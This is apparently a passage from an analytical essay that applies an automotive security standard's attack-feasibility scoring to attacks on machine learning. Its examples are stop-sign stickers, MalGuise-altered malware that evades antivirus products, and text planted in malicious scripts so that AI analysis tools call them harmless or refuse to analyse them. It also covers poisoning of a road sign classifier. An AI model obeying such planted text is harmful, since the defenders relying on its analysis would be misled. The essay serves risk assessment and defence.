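A crash at a junction can kill, so the harm is severe. In the standard's example matrix, severe harm gives a risk value of 2 if feasibility is very low and 5 if it is high. According to Breier and Hou, companies commonly act on values of 3 or more. The record rater's company would therefore accept the risk, while the demonstration rater's would have to act on it.

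How much one susceptible car out of four matters depends on which car the analyst is rating. When several attack paths lead to the same harm, the standard suggests using the grade of the easiest. Each of the six sticker designs is a path, so one working design is enough for the susceptible car, and the four that failed don't lower its grade. But success on one maker's car is not an attack path against another's. Only two of the four cars could read stop signs, so the evidence for an untested car is one model that two designs fooled and one that resisted all six.

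Breier and Hou propose a rule for hardware that gives no credit for resistance until somebody has documented or tested it, where the harm is serious. If the same rule applied to stickers, the burden would fall on the carmaker, because an untested car would get the demonstration rater's grade of high. The maker could then try the known designs on its car. If every design failed, an attacker would again need months of research. That would raise the two-value rater's time score from 4 to 17 and bring the total to 28 points, which is graded very low.

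The grade for stickers may not affect the company's decision. Breier and Hou say that one attack path dominates another if it can cause all the same harms and scores no higher on any factor. A bag over the sign scores 1 point, for opportunity, and hides the sign from every car. If the analyst rates the harm "car fails to stop at a junction" by its easiest path, the feasibility is high whatever the stickers score. If the company has already accepted the risk of missing signs, that decision covers the stickers too. But the bag may not cause all the same harms. Somebody will probably remove it quickly, whereas stickers that look like graffiti could stay up for weeks and affect more cars.

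### An altered file that passes a malware filter

The point system comes from the evaluation of IT products, so it also suits an antivirus program. Suppose anyone can install the product, and the attack automatically alters malware until the product accepts it.

| Factor | Demonstration rater | Record rater | Two-value rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 17 | 4 |
| Expertise | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
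| Opportunity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **4, high** | **23, low** | **10, high** |
| Observed use | Not considered | None known for computed changes | None known for computed changes |

The demonstration rater can point to *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), which introduced the MalGuise attack and tested it with 1,000 malicious programs on five commercial antivirus products. The attack succeeded more than 30% of the time against four of them. For three of the products, more than 90% of the files that evaded detection had changes in only one block of code. A proficient programmer should be able to repeat a published method in about a week.

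All three raters give no points for knowledge or opportunity, because an attacker can install the product and test files against it privately. The attack needs only an ordinary computer. The record rater's estimate of six months is plausible, since the specialist at Outflank spent about three months on a tool that got past Microsoft's product 8% of the time. The two-value rater allows an expert a month to adapt a published method to the current version of the product.

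The record rater's grade depends heavily on how the analyst words the attack. Criminals have long disguised malware with packing tools. If "altered file" includes files disguised this way, a proficient attacker needs less than a day, and the total drops from 23 to 3, which gives a grade of high.

None of the five factors measures how often an attack succeeds. MalGuise later got past three other products only about 15% of the time, but this would not change the demonstration rater's scores. Breier and Hou count unreliability as extra time, which works if each attempt takes time or effort. In one of their hardware examples, researchers needed about 300,000 attempts to copy the software from a car's instrument cluster, but these took only about three days. An attacker can also test altered files quickly, but has to drive past the sign to test each sticker design.

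*PhantomCall* makes the related point that an attack taking hours per file poses a different risk from one taking minutes. The point table scores both 0 for time, but the difference matters to a criminal who needs thousands of varied files.

### Text planted to disrupt AI analysis

Here the attacker adds a sentence to a malicious script, hoping that an AI tool will call it harmless or refuse to analyse it.

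| Factor | Demonstration rater | Record rater | Two-value rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Expertise | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Opportunity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1, high** | **1, high** | **8, high** |
| Observed use | Not considered | Attempts | Attempts, no known success |

The demonstration rater relies on Cisco's tests, in which the most effective technique changed the model's answer in about 35% of runs. A layman can copy such a sentence in minutes. The record rater gives the same scores because malware authors have done this. All three raters give a point for opportunity because the attacker can send the file at any time but can't make the defender show it to a model.

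The two-value rater requires the sentence to work against a particular defender. That takes some skill and perhaps a week of trials on similar tools. Knowing which model the defender uses and how the tool presents the file to that model also helps, and the rater counts this as restricted information.

The record rater's grade depends on whether an attempted attack is enough or a successful one is required. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* describes attack potential as the effort needed for a successful attack, and nobody has reported a product that failed because of planted text. A record rater who requires a known success would have to assume six months of research by an expert with confidential knowledge of the defender's tool. That would bring the total to 31 and change the grade from high to very low on the same evidence.

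The rating also depends on when the rater looks. In August 2026 McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, mentioned one malware sample from the wild that attempted this. Two months later Cisco's researchers published their count of 84. A 2025 report by Check Point Research, cited in *ALIBI* (2026), called its find a "malware prototype", which a strict record rater might not count as an attack.

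Blocking the copied sentence would barely lower the grade. McHugh recommends classifying these attacks by what the attacker wants the model to do, because many wordings can produce the same action. An attacker whose sentence stops working could write another in a day, so the time score would stay at 0. A tool that reliably treats everything in the file as evidence would be a much bigger obstacle.

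### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from the two-value rater's scores and changes one assumption in each row.

| Attack and starting total | Changed assumption | New total and grade |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers (15, medium) | A proficient programmer is enough | 12, high |
| Stickers | A hired test car counts as standard equipment | 11, high |
| Stickers | The attacker needs the maker's confidential model | 22, low |
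| Stickers | The work takes up to six months | 28, very low |
| Altered file (10, high) | The attacker needs confidential knowledge of the product | 17, medium |
| Altered file | The attacker has little chance to test against the product | 20, low |
| Altered file | The work takes up to six months | 23, low |
| Planted text (8, high) | The attacker needs confidential knowledge of the tool | 12, high |
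| Planted text | The defender rarely shows files to a model | 17, medium |
| Planted text | The work takes up to six months | 24, low |

The sticker attack's grade is the least stable. It can change just because raters disagree about whether a hired car is special equipment, and its possible grades cover the whole scale. The planted text attack keeps its high grade unless the attacker needs months or rarely gets an opportunity.

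Time changes the grade in all three cases, and so does the number of points given for six months. If six months counted for 10 points instead of 17, the totals in the three six-month rows would be 21 (low), 16 (medium) and 17 (medium). Each grade would be one higher than in the table for the same attack.

### Published ratings of attacks on vehicles

Kühr and colleagues published ratings for 14 attacks in their physical-world group. Six were low risk, and all six assumed white-box knowledge. The five high-risk attacks used light or projected images and assumed no knowledge of the model. The team gave 11 points for white-box knowledge, 5 for partial knowledge and 0 for black-box access. It calculated the risk from the harm I and the feasibility F, each graded from 1 to 4, as

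R = 5 × I × F / 16, rounded, with a minimum of 1

One of the low-risk attacks was the 2019 method by Zhao and colleagues, which later hid a stop sign from a production car. It got 11 points for knowledge, 4 for equipment and 0 for opportunity. A low-risk grade needs at least 20 points, so expertise must have added 6 or 8, for a total of 21 or 23.

Since Wang and colleagues used the method without access to the car's model, the 11 points should be 0 for that car. This lowers the total to 10 or 12 and raises the grade from low to high. But Kühr and colleagues also left out elapsed time. Adding 4 points for a month's work brings the total to 14 or 16, a medium grade. Both corrections are reasonable, and together they raise the published grade by one step.

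Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried instead to measure the attacker's effort directly, for a poisoning attack on a road sign classifier. Tampering with half of the training pictures reduced accuracy from 94% to 6%. The attack took 21 steps and about 17 minutes, including training, and used 9% of the processor's capacity and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. They concluded that they could not combine these figures into a single value for effort because the figures had no common unit.

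The car standard converts everything into points, which makes attacks comparable, but somebody has to choose the conversion rates. The 17 minutes would score 0 for time, although they don't include the work of designing the attack.

### How far raters agree

There is little published evidence on how consistently analysts rate attacks on machine learning. *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022) draws on experience at a car-parts supplier to discuss the standard's limits in producing realistic and consistent feasibility ratings. According to Breier and Hou, Greiner and colleagues found that analysts understand the window of opportunity very differently. That finding is based on professional experience rather than a measured rate of disagreement. Breier and Hou haven't measured their own method's consistency across analysts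 either.

The closest figures come from other rating tasks. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls on a scale from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and were within one level of each other in 29. One level is a small difference on that scale, but it can mean 13 points in the attack potential table. If two raters had a 60% chance of agreeing on each of the table's five factors, independently of the others, they would give identical scores on all five about 8% of the time. They would agree on the final grade more often, since different scores can fall in the same band.

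Raters agree much more when they are given a fixed scenario. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) reports a test in which eight people from universities and industry rated 25 threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments. Pairs of raters chose the same severity band 92% of the time. They had practised on two examples, and the questionnaire specified the system design for each threat. They were rating severity, so the result doesn't carry over directly to feasibility. But it suggests that an analyst who wants consistent grades should first specify the car, the attacker's starting point and what counts as success.

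Another option is to ask more people. *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013) reports that 39 experts ranked the same possible attacks very differently, but that combining their opinions gave a more consistent result. Averaging helps when raters misjudge the same attack in different directions, but not when they have different attackers in mind. The demonstration rater's 5 points for the stickers and the record rater's 35 average 20, a low grade that fits neither an attacker copying a proven design nor one starting from scratch.
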